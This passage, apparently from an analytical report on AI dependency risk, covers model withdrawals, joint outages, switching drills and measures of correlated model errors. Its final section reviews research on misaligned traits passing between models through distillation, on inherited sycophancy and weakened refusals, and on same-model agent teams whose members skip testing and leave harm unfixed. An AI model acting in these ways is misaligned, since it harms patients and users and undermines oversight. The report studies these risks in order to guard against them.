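The case shows that a political decision can remove a working model within hours and from every host at once. Buying Fable 5 through two clouds gave no protection. An order can also affect customers it doesn't target, as it did American customers here. Political decisions can also affect all of a provider's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. A second American provider would protect a customer from an order against one company, but not from a rule covering all American providers.

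The case is a weak test of deep dependence, though. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have rebuilt critical work around it. Those that had moved from Opus 4.8 could return to it without changing provider, probably with little new work. Losing a model after two years of use, with no earlier version still on sale, would be a much harder test.

Customers whose software adopted Anthropic's newest model automatically were most at risk of a surprise. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for model names, aliases and fallback settings that still pointed to the suspended models. It also advised them to check whether a substitute needed review before they switched, and to record when access stopped and which model took over. With enough of those records, a researcher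 could compare early adopters of Fable 5 with customers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Wu's outage estimates can't substitute for those records because they exclude disruptions longer than 24 hours.

### Britain's estimate of the cost

Britain asked for an exemption from the June order and didn't get one. The Next Web points out that the country has no frontier model (one of the most advanced) of its own. In August, Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of losing access to such models. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was to examine the economic and security effects on consumers and businesses, and to finish within weeks. The evidence that this assessment was ordered is a newspaper report relayed by a company that writes about AI risk, and it includes no figure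 for the cost of losing access.

Any such estimate depends heavily on how quickly people can switch:

cost = sum, over days, of (daily value of work that relies on the models × share not replaced that day)

Suppose £10 million of work a day relies on the lost models. Substitutes replace 40% of it on the first day and 10 percentage points more each day, reaching 80% on the fifth. The daily losses are £6 million, £5 million, £4 million, £3 million and £2 million, or £20 million over the five days. The total would be £50 million if none of the work could switch, and £10 million if 80% of it could switch at once. The estimate would also need separate figures for losing one model, one provider and every American provider, because each loss leaves different substitutes.

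As a more immediate step, a paper described by the University of Surrey (2026) recommends adding loss of access to national risk registers and procurement terms. It also recommends access guarantees between governments, since a commercial contract would not have stopped the June order.

### The joint outage of 3 September 2026

A second provider is useful only if it is working when the first one fails. WIRED reported these times for the September outages of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, converted here to UTC:

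| Service | Problems began | Recovery | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix in place at 15:17 | Routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' incident records that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's problems to the end of Anthropic's. If OpenAI's fix worked immediately, the overlap was only 34 minutes. Some users also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

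Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic had agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. After the outage, the company behind Grok apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but didn't name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Anthropic didn't name an outside cause, and it also uses other companies' infrastructure, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed.

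ChatGPT's part is harder to explain. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions a theory from social media that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which doesn't quite rule out a role for extra demand. OpenAI explains that on 14 July a faulty routing change had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and overloaded it. But there is no direct evidence that a rush of users contributed in September.

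CircleID points out that for a firm whose only backup is another AI provider, the effect is much the same whether or not the failures share a cause. Firms may also be slow to notice a second failure. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a service log, shows that the university's IT office posted at 15:29 UTC that Claude was also having problems, about two hours after those problems began.

A joint outage can show how much one model covers for another. If dependents lose 10 points of output when only M fails and 25 when M and N fail together, then N normally covers about 15 points when M fails alone. One morning in September is too little evidence for a firm figure, but any company with hourly records could compare that morning with earlier outages of a single provider.

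### Running a switching drill

An organisation can test how easily it could replace a model before an outage happens. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers.

The hypothetical hospital would first record the normal speed, error rate and cost of each critical task. It would then block M for one task at a time. Vendors would have to block M too, because the hospital's backup note service also runs on M and would otherwise seem to be a working replacement. The first trials should use past cases, so that mistakes can't affect patients. Live trials can follow, with staff checking every result and able to switch back to M.

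Time to recover runs from the moment M stops until the task is back to its normal volume at acceptable quality. It includes the time staff need to notice the problem, so a drill that everyone knows about in advance will make recovery look too fast. The people responsible for patients' safety should always know about a drill in advance, but other staff don't need to.

To measure the loss of quality, reviewers grade both models' answers to the same cases without knowing which model wrote which. A small trial can mislead. If M makes errors in 8 of 200 letters and N in 14, N's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 points lower than M's to 7.5 points higher. With the same error rates in 1,000 letters, the range narrows to between 1 and 5 points higher. (These ranges treat the two models' errors as independent.)

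Cost should include staff time as well as the substitute's bill. To test capacity, the hospital needs to send N its full peak workload, since a few test requests would not reveal a usage limit. The results might look like this:

| Task | Time to recover | Errors with M | Errors with substitute | Extra cost per day | Share of peak workload handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up bookings | 10 minutes | 2% | 2% | $50 | 100% |
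| Discharge letters | 35 minutes for the part it can handle | 4% | 7% | $300 | 40% |
| Prescription checks | Not within 8 hours | 1% | Not measured | $2,000 for extra pharmacists | 0% |

Averaging the three rows would hide the worst one. The pharmacy's on-site checker would keep working during an outage at M's provider, but a dangerous flaw in M could force the pharmacy to fine-tune and test a different model. In a calculation of terminal loss under tolerant dependency, only the bookings have a fallback that handles the full workload. The hospital should record the prescription result as "not within 8 hours" rather than leave it blank, because a blank could be mistaken for an untested task.

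The drill's length also matters, because staff can make up for a poor substitute by working late for one evening, but not for three weeks. Wu found a second drop two days after an outage, which is a good reason to keep measuring for several days after M returns. The hospital also needs to repeat the drill when it changes a model, a vendor or the instructions it gives them.

### When everyone switches at once

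A drill at one hospital can't show whether a substitute has room for every hospital that would switch to it. Suppose 500 hospitals name N as their fallback and each needs 40 requests a minute at peak, or 20,000 altogether. If N's provider has room for 6,000 more, it can serve 150 of them. All 500 could pass drills held on different days, yet 350 would be without a model if M failed. If the provider accepted requests from all 500, the overload could also slow or stop N for its existing customers, who never used M.

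There is little public evidence on how close providers are to this limit. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* reports that traffic to Claude and Gemini rose slightly during one ChatGPT outage and that most rival services stayed stable. This suggests that rivals can handle short outages, when many users wait, but not that they could handle a withdrawal lasting weeks. Among model disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry, overload accounted for 19%. But 95% of providers' status reports give no cause, so the true share could be quite different.

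A health ministry could collect the hospitals' fallback plans, add up the peak demand they would place on each provider, and ask that provider how much it could serve. Contracts for reserved capacity would help, as long as the provider hasn't promised the same capacity to several customers.

Hospitals could also pause non-critical requests during an outage. If only a fifth of their requests are critical, all 500 hospitals together would then need 4,000 requests a minute, which is within N's limit. But banks and airlines may be planning to use the same spare capacity, so the ministry's total would have to include their requests too.

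## Measuring whether AI systems fail together

A dependency graph doesn't show whether failures are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than if the systems were independent. Two services built on the same base model may err on different patients, for example if one checks the model's answers against a drug database. Conversely, separately trained models may cause two services to misread the same abbreviation because the models learned from similar text.

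*The AI resilience challenge*, a report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, distinguishes "concentration" from "correlation". Concentration is reliance on a common provider, model or infrastructure, while correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*).

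The report describes the problem but does not measure how often such failures happen, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. One of its examples, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, was a case of concentration and did not involve AI. Evidence that AI systems fail together therefore has to come from tests.

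### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two systems each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10%, or 1%, of cases. The correlation coefficient, ρ, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both systems always err on the same cases. For two systems with the same error rate p:

both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, both systems are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of cases. If a hospital uses one system to check the other, the checker then misses 55% of the main system's mistakes, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

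When two systems have different error rates, the correlation between their errors can't reach 1. If one system errs on 5% of cases and another on 20%, the correlation is at most about 0.46, even if the weaker system repeats every one of the better system's mistakes. It is therefore safer to report both the correlation and the share of cases that both systems get wrong.

For more than two systems, a common summary is the effective number of independent systems:

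effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten systems with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent systems. Adding more systems with the same correlation cannot raise the equivalent number of independent systems above 2.

This formula concerns the variance of an average. It applies if, say, ten models each estimate how long a patient will stay and the hospital averages their estimates. It does not give the chance that all ten systems fail at once, because very different patterns of error can produce the same correlation between pairs:

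| Pattern of errors | Each system wrong | Any given pair both wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On half the cases all ten give one shared answer, which is wrong 10% of the time; on the rest they err independently, also 10% of the time | 10% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Two cases in 11 are hard, and each system independently gets 55% of those wrong; no system errs on the rest | 10% | 5.5% | 0.05% |

Total failure is about 100 times as likely under the first pattern. A hospital with ten systems can learn how often all of them fail together only by counting those cases directly.

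### How a better shared algorithm can make decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each user alone. This can happen without any outage or unusual event.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking, and candidates always accept. A firm can rank candidates with its own human reviewers, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

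For a small example, suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. Each ranking puts the strong candidate either first or, if it is mistaken, last. The reviewers are right 50% of the time and the algorithm 70%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate:

| | Other firm uses reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses reviewers | 37.5% | 32.5% |
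| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm has a better chance of hiring the strong candidate if it uses the algorithm, so both choose it. The algorithm is right 70% of the time, so one of the firms hires the strong candidate 70% of the time, and each firm has a 35% chance. If both had kept their reviewers, with each set independently right 50% of the time, the strong candidate would have missed out only when both sets were wrong, so one of the firms would have hired that person 75% of the time.

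In this example, the result holds only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, a firm would do better to keep its reviewers when its competitor uses the algorithm. Above it, two firms that share the algorithm do better than two that keep their reviewers. Sharing the algorithm is also better if at least 29% of mistaken rankings put the strong candidate second rather than last, because the firm that hires second then often corrects the error.

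The general theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that ranking. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them worse off in total. The theorem doesn't show how wide the range of harmful accuracy levels is or whether any real hiring tool falls within it. It also concerns competitors who choose from one pool, so we can infer little from it about hospitals that write letters for their own patients.

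### How often language models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made a large comparison of models' errors using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
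|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Agreement exceeded the random figure for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM. On Hugging Face, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and having the same architecture with about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A hospital that buys the two best models from two companies may therefore get less protection than it expects.

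However, random guessing is a low baseline. Exam writers often include one wrong answer that looks right, and two students who have never met may both choose it. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two very accurate models could share every wrong answer and still fail together on only one question in 1,000.

Shared wrong answers matter most when someone relies on disagreement between AI systems to catch mistakes. The hospital's pharmacist would notice a problem if two systems recommended different wrong drugs, but not if both recommended the same one.

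Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 stand out in the HELM data because they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A match that close is a good reason to ask whether the dependency graph is missing a link.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the models' ratings with their own. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated. Part of that correlation may come from the humans, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

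They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model drawn at random from the set, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, since all would interview the same quarter. The 20% overstates the harm from shared errors, because some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job. But it shows that 20 models give applicants far fewer separate chances than 20 independent decisions would.

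### Adjusting for chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure to remove this effect, called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Leaving out one refinement, it is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

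Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 1.3 points, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

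Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This matters for oversight because developers often use one model to grade or supervise another, and a model is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself. Both studies tested only models from before mid-2025. The trend suggests that today's stronger models may share even more of their errors, but only a new test could confirm it.

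### The objection from question difficulty

Both studies compare models with a baseline in which every question is equally hard, but real questions vary in difficulty. If two models have nothing in common except that each fails on hard questions, they will fail together more often than this baseline predicts. In the second pattern in the earlier table, for example, the systems' errors on the hard cases were independent of each other, yet the correlation across all cases was 0.5.

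Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much this matters. Garg had also worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors, and Raghavan on the 2021 hiring theorem, so the criticism comes from people who helped to build the case for worrying about monoculture. They returned to the same two leaderboards and adjusted for difficulty with item response theory, a method that exam designers use. It works as follows:

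1. List which models answered which questions correctly.
2. Estimate an ability θ for each model and two numbers for each question, its easiness d and its discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The model's chance of a right answer is σ(a × θ + d), where σ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability.
3. Score each actual answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the estimated chance. The difference is called the residual. A model that had a 90% chance and got the question wrong has a residual of −0.9.
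4. Calculate the correlation between two models' residuals across all the questions. If it is well above zero, the two models surprise the method on the same questions and in the same direction.

The hard-case pattern shows why this can remove a correlation. Of 2,200 cases, 400 are hard, and each of two systems gets 220 of the hard cases wrong and no others. Both are wrong on 121 cases, whereas the simple baseline predicts 22. Once the method accounts for which cases are hard, it predicts that both will be wrong on 55% × 55% of the 400, which is also 121, so the residual correlation is zero.

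On the real data, adjusting for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations found by the earlier methods and made some slightly negative. For multiple-choice questions, Jo and colleagues fitted a difficulty for each answer option, so the adjustment also accounts for wrong answers that almost any model is likely to pick.

But the adjustment can hide a monoculture, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model had the same false information about a drug, all of them would fail the questions about it, and the method would rate those questions as very hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the models appeared almost unrelated. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models emerged, because the added models correctly answered some questions that OpenAI's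 models got wrong. The same thing happened with 40 small statistical models of one type that predicted people's incomes.

They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so no measure of monoculture is neutral. An analyst has to decide which kinds of agreement to treat as normal and choose a set of models varied enough to reveal the rest.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a richer version of the method sorted the models into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' origins better than they matched overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. On the HELM leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work.

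A hospital can use the raw share of joint failures to judge how much protection a second system gives. If M and another model, N, both fail on difficult prescriptions, N will not catch M's mistakes there, and knowing that difficulty was the cause does not make the patient safer. The adjusted correlation has a narrower use, which is to help the hospital decide what to do about the joint failures. If it is high, a less similar model may help, and if it is near zero, the hard cases probably need a person or better information.

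### A test with 395 models

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) applied both kinds of measure to 395 models and 27,842 questions in August 2026. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median residual correlation was −0.018 after a similar adjustment for difficulty and discrimination. The CAPA result alone looks like strong evidence of monoculture.

These figures don't show that difficulty explains everything. They use different formulas, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much difficulty explains. The median is also near zero partly because the method chooses each question's difficulty so that the models' unexpected successes and failures on it roughly cancel. This pushes the average correlation between models toward zero whether or not some of them share a flaw. The pairs of models whose correlations stay well above zero are more informative than the median.

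Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. The public files don't include the individual answers, so outsiders can't rerun the whole analysis.

To avoid some of these problems, Zinner gave ten models 1,500 new questions, and every model answered all of them. After the adjustment, models from different families still tended slightly to fail together (dependence of 0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093), though much less than in the raw figures.

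Knowing which company made each model barely helped predict which models would fail together. Zinner grouped models by their actual failures and compared those groups with the companies that made the models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the scores were 0.012 in the large dataset and −0.071 in the new test. The dataset covers only six families of models and the test only ten models, so the company may still matter in other sets. Even so, the number of vendors is a poor measure of how many independent systems there are.

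Zinner also tested what happens when models receive the same bad input. A severe conflict between instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common. Giving every model the same wrong evidence had a modest effect in an older set of models, but a newer test with only 100 questions was too imprecise to confirm it. These tests matter for products that look up information before they answer. If the hospital's two note services both read an out-of-date allergy list, using different models won't prevent the error.

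### Shared errors in forecasts

Errors in forecasts are harder to interpret, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how an uncertain event will turn out. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

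Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as one source. By the formula for the effective number, three forecasters with that correlation are worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. (The paper gives 1.3.)

But the 0.77 is weak evidence of a shared flaw. Suppose two people who know nothing about the events independently pick random numbers around 50%, typically about 20 points above or below it. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors will be about 0.86, because both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes those figures from another study. Individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions would be a much better comparison.

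The models' average errors are more convincing evidence, because averaging largely cancels out the luck in individual events. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Spiro suggests that the models may have learned similar habits from overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback or similar architectures, but could not separate these causes. Models can also pass traits to one another, as the next section explains.

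Spiro then tested whether people had begun to copy the models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the forecasts on Metaculus moved towards the models' answers. They also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't rule out a modest one. If people start to defer to models, human review will catch fewer of the models' shared mistakes.

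### Models trained on the same records

Suppose ten hospitals each train a model to spot a rare drug reaction, all using the same patient records. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies when such models can avoid failing together. It measures the chance that every model is wrong about a given case. If three models each learned from a separate sample of records and each had a 20% chance of being wrong about the case, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

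When models share training records, the chance that they fail together depends on why they fail. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. If an unlucky choice caused the error, training again on the same records can fix it. If the records lack the necessary information, every model trained on them will probably make the same mistake.

If one patient in 1,000 has the condition that causes the reaction, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance of including no such patient. All ten hospitals' models would then lack the same information, however many times anyone trained them. With 3,000 records the chance falls to 5%, and with 5,000 to 0.7%. The paper proves that in the worst case, making joint failure on a particular case very unlikely requires more data, and the amount grows with the logarithm of the safety level. In the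 example, each further tenfold reduction in the chance takes about 2,300 more records.

Joint failure is easier to reduce when the errors come from random choices in training. The paper proves that training repeatedly on one dataset can make joint failure exponentially less likely as the number of models grows. This requires a replicable training method, meaning one that nearly always produces the same model from different samples when the random choices are the same. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classification and new training runs, so they don't show that asking a finished model the same question twice will remove its mistakes.

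### A measurement protocol

These studies suggest a practical procedure for comparing two or more systems that do the same job:

1. Define a failure before looking at any results. Draw cases at random from real work, and keep a separate set of rare but dangerous ones, since a random sample may contain none.
2. Get the correct answers from records or from qualified people. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it marks shared mistakes as correct and so overrates weaker models.
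3. Run each finished product, with its own instructions, databases and checks, on identical cases in the same week. Save the full answers and the version of every model.
4. Count the cases that both systems get wrong, and compare the count with the product of their error rates. Report how often they give the same wrong answer as well.
5. Repeat the analysis with an adjustment for difficulty. Estimate difficulty from a varied set of models or, better, from how often people get each case wrong, since people are less likely to share a flaw that all the models have. Jo and colleagues advise choosing the baselines in advance, on the basis of theory, and explaining any disagreement between them.
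6. Change one component at a time. Blier-Wong's proposal for insurers, to replace only the shared model and keep everything else fixed, shows how much of the overlap comes from that model.
7. Give all the systems the same faulty input, such as an outdated allergy list, and count the joint failures again.

The rarer the errors, the more test cases are needed. If two systems each err on 10% of cases, 11 joint failures in 200 cases put the true joint failure rate between about 3% and 10%, clearly above the 1% expected if the systems were independent. If each errs on only 1% of cases, even 1,000 cases with no joint failures are compatible with a correlation of nearly 0.3 between their errors.

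The invented hospital could use the procedure to choose a backup for its note service. Suppose all three services below get 10% of notes wrong, and the hospital tests them on 1,000 consultations:

| Pair | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in the test | Correlation | Same wrong answer when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main service and current backup, both on M | 10 | 82 | 0.8 | 90% |
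| Main service and a new backup on N | 10 | 46 | 0.4 | 50% |

With the current backup, 74 of the 82 joint failures would produce matching errors that nobody could detect by comparing the two notes. With a backup on N, there would be 23 such failures. The switch is therefore worthwhile, even though N is no more accurate than M and the two models' errors are far from independent.

If the 46 remaining failures are mostly recordings that people also find hard to understand, a third model will probably add little, and better microphones might do more. If people find those recordings easy, the two models may share a flaw, and the hospital should try a less similar model. The hospital would need to repeat the test whenever a vendor changes its model, because an update could make the two models' errors more alike without changing either model's accuracy.

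## What shared values and dispositions mean for alignment risk

Alignment risk is the chance that an AI system acts against what its developers or users intend, even when it is working normally. The argument that a shared base model raises this risk has four steps:

1. Training gives a base model dispositions and values, meaning what it favours when goals conflict.
2. The model's dependents inherit some of them.
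3. A flaw that appears only in rare conditions can therefore appear in many places at once.
4. Checks that run on the same model may share the flaw and miss it.

### Where a model's values come from

Developers usually pretrain a model to predict text, then use example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant, a stage called post-training. Some of the assistant's values come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during post-training. They put questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten existing reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based models to words about individual goals, such as "freedom".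 The pretrained models showed the same difference, and it reappeared when the researchers trained new reward models from both families on identical data.

One-word answers are very different from decisions about patients. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which is more relevant to safety, found that models whose pretraining included positive text about AI stayed better aligned than the others after identical post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that models' cognitive biases depended more on their pretraining than on the instructions developers later trained them to follow. The first step of the argument is therefore well supported, at least for the open models in these studies.

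### What dependents inherit

A product that calls M through the API runs on M's weights, so it has all of M's dispositions. The vendor's instructions and checks can hide a disposition or bring it out, but they can't remove it. Fine-tuned copies are less predictable.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models from early pretraining to release. Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, added a user reply that disagreed, and recorded whether the model changed its verdict. Most of the models already gave in before post-training, so models built from them could inherit the general tendency.

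The questions on which a model gave in most, however, depended mainly on its own post-training. For the released model Tülu-3 8B, predicting those questions from an earlier version, taken late in its post-training, removed 85% of the error, after allowing for how the model answered without pressure. Predicting them from a sibling with the same pretrained weights but different post-training removed only 19%. Two vendors that start from the same pretrained weights might therefore both produce a discharge agent that gives in to an insistent doctor, but over different patients, so testing one agent would be a poor guide to where the other fails.

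Whether a disposition survives fine-tuning also depends on what the fine-tuning teaches. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model a concern for animals partway through its training. The concern survived later training on code but weakened under training in general helpfulness. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that scored alike on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. After identical further training, some lost more of their tendency to refuse than others, depending on the last part of their pretraining. A vendor therefore has to test its own fine-tuned copy of M, because it can't infer from M's test scores that the copy will refuse a dangerous request.

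### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that another model wrote, even if the data seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

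The effect extends beyond harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues also found that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026).

Cloud and colleagues' theory suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this in thousands of training runs with small models and harmless preferences. It compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

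| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal, in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights are not necessary for the effect, but they make it much stronger when the student learns from the teacher's finished text. This advantage disappeared when the student learned instead from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which is how developers often train small models.

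Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile because in their tests it vanished when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter, and it usually faded when the opening instructions differed between training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers under its training instructions and in 12.9% with no instructions. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replies that the effect also appears when all the weights are retrained, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues confirm this for one small model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. These results show that transfer can happen, but not how often it does in commercial training.

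This is another reason to show distillation on a dependency map. If a vendor trains a small model on M's discharge letters after deleting every letter with a mistake, the small model could still acquire M's tendency to send doubtful cases home, especially if it descends from M. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and block such transfer without knowing the trait in advance.

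### When a rare flaw appears in many places

Suppose M does something dangerous in one request out of a million. A vendor that tests 10,000 cases has a 1% chance of seeing it. A note service that sends 40 million requests a month to M will encounter it about 40 times a month.

Whether those 40 cases occur together depends on what triggers them. If the trigger is a rare combination of diagnoses, the cases will be scattered across hospitals and weeks, and each will look like an isolated mistake. If the trigger reaches every hospital on the same day, as a drug recall would, they could all occur that day. The third step of the argument therefore requires a common trigger as well as a common flaw. Testers can look for such triggers by listing events that would affect all of M's dependents at once and simulating each one.

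Sharing a model also makes rare flaws easier to find if its users pool their tests. Forty vendors that each run 10,000 different cases together have a 33% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, and a warning from one would be useful to all. Vendors using different models would learn much less from each other's tests.

### Checks that run on the same model

Kim and colleagues found that models tend to overlook mistakes they share, which supports the fourth step. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the same can happen with values, since a Llama-based reward model may reward a slant that a Gemma-based one would penalize. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls it "monoculture collapse" when agents on one model fail on the same inputs, and warns that adding more identical agents can strengthen a false consensus.

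*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on the same model can check each other's work. The researchers asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000, but no program could do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all on the same model, divided it.

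With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. The ranking changed in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team using the same model will behave elsewhere.

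Diffusion of responsibility was the main cause in the sepsis task. Team members tested the finished software less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap there, but less in the news task. Adding reviewers that ran on the same model didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

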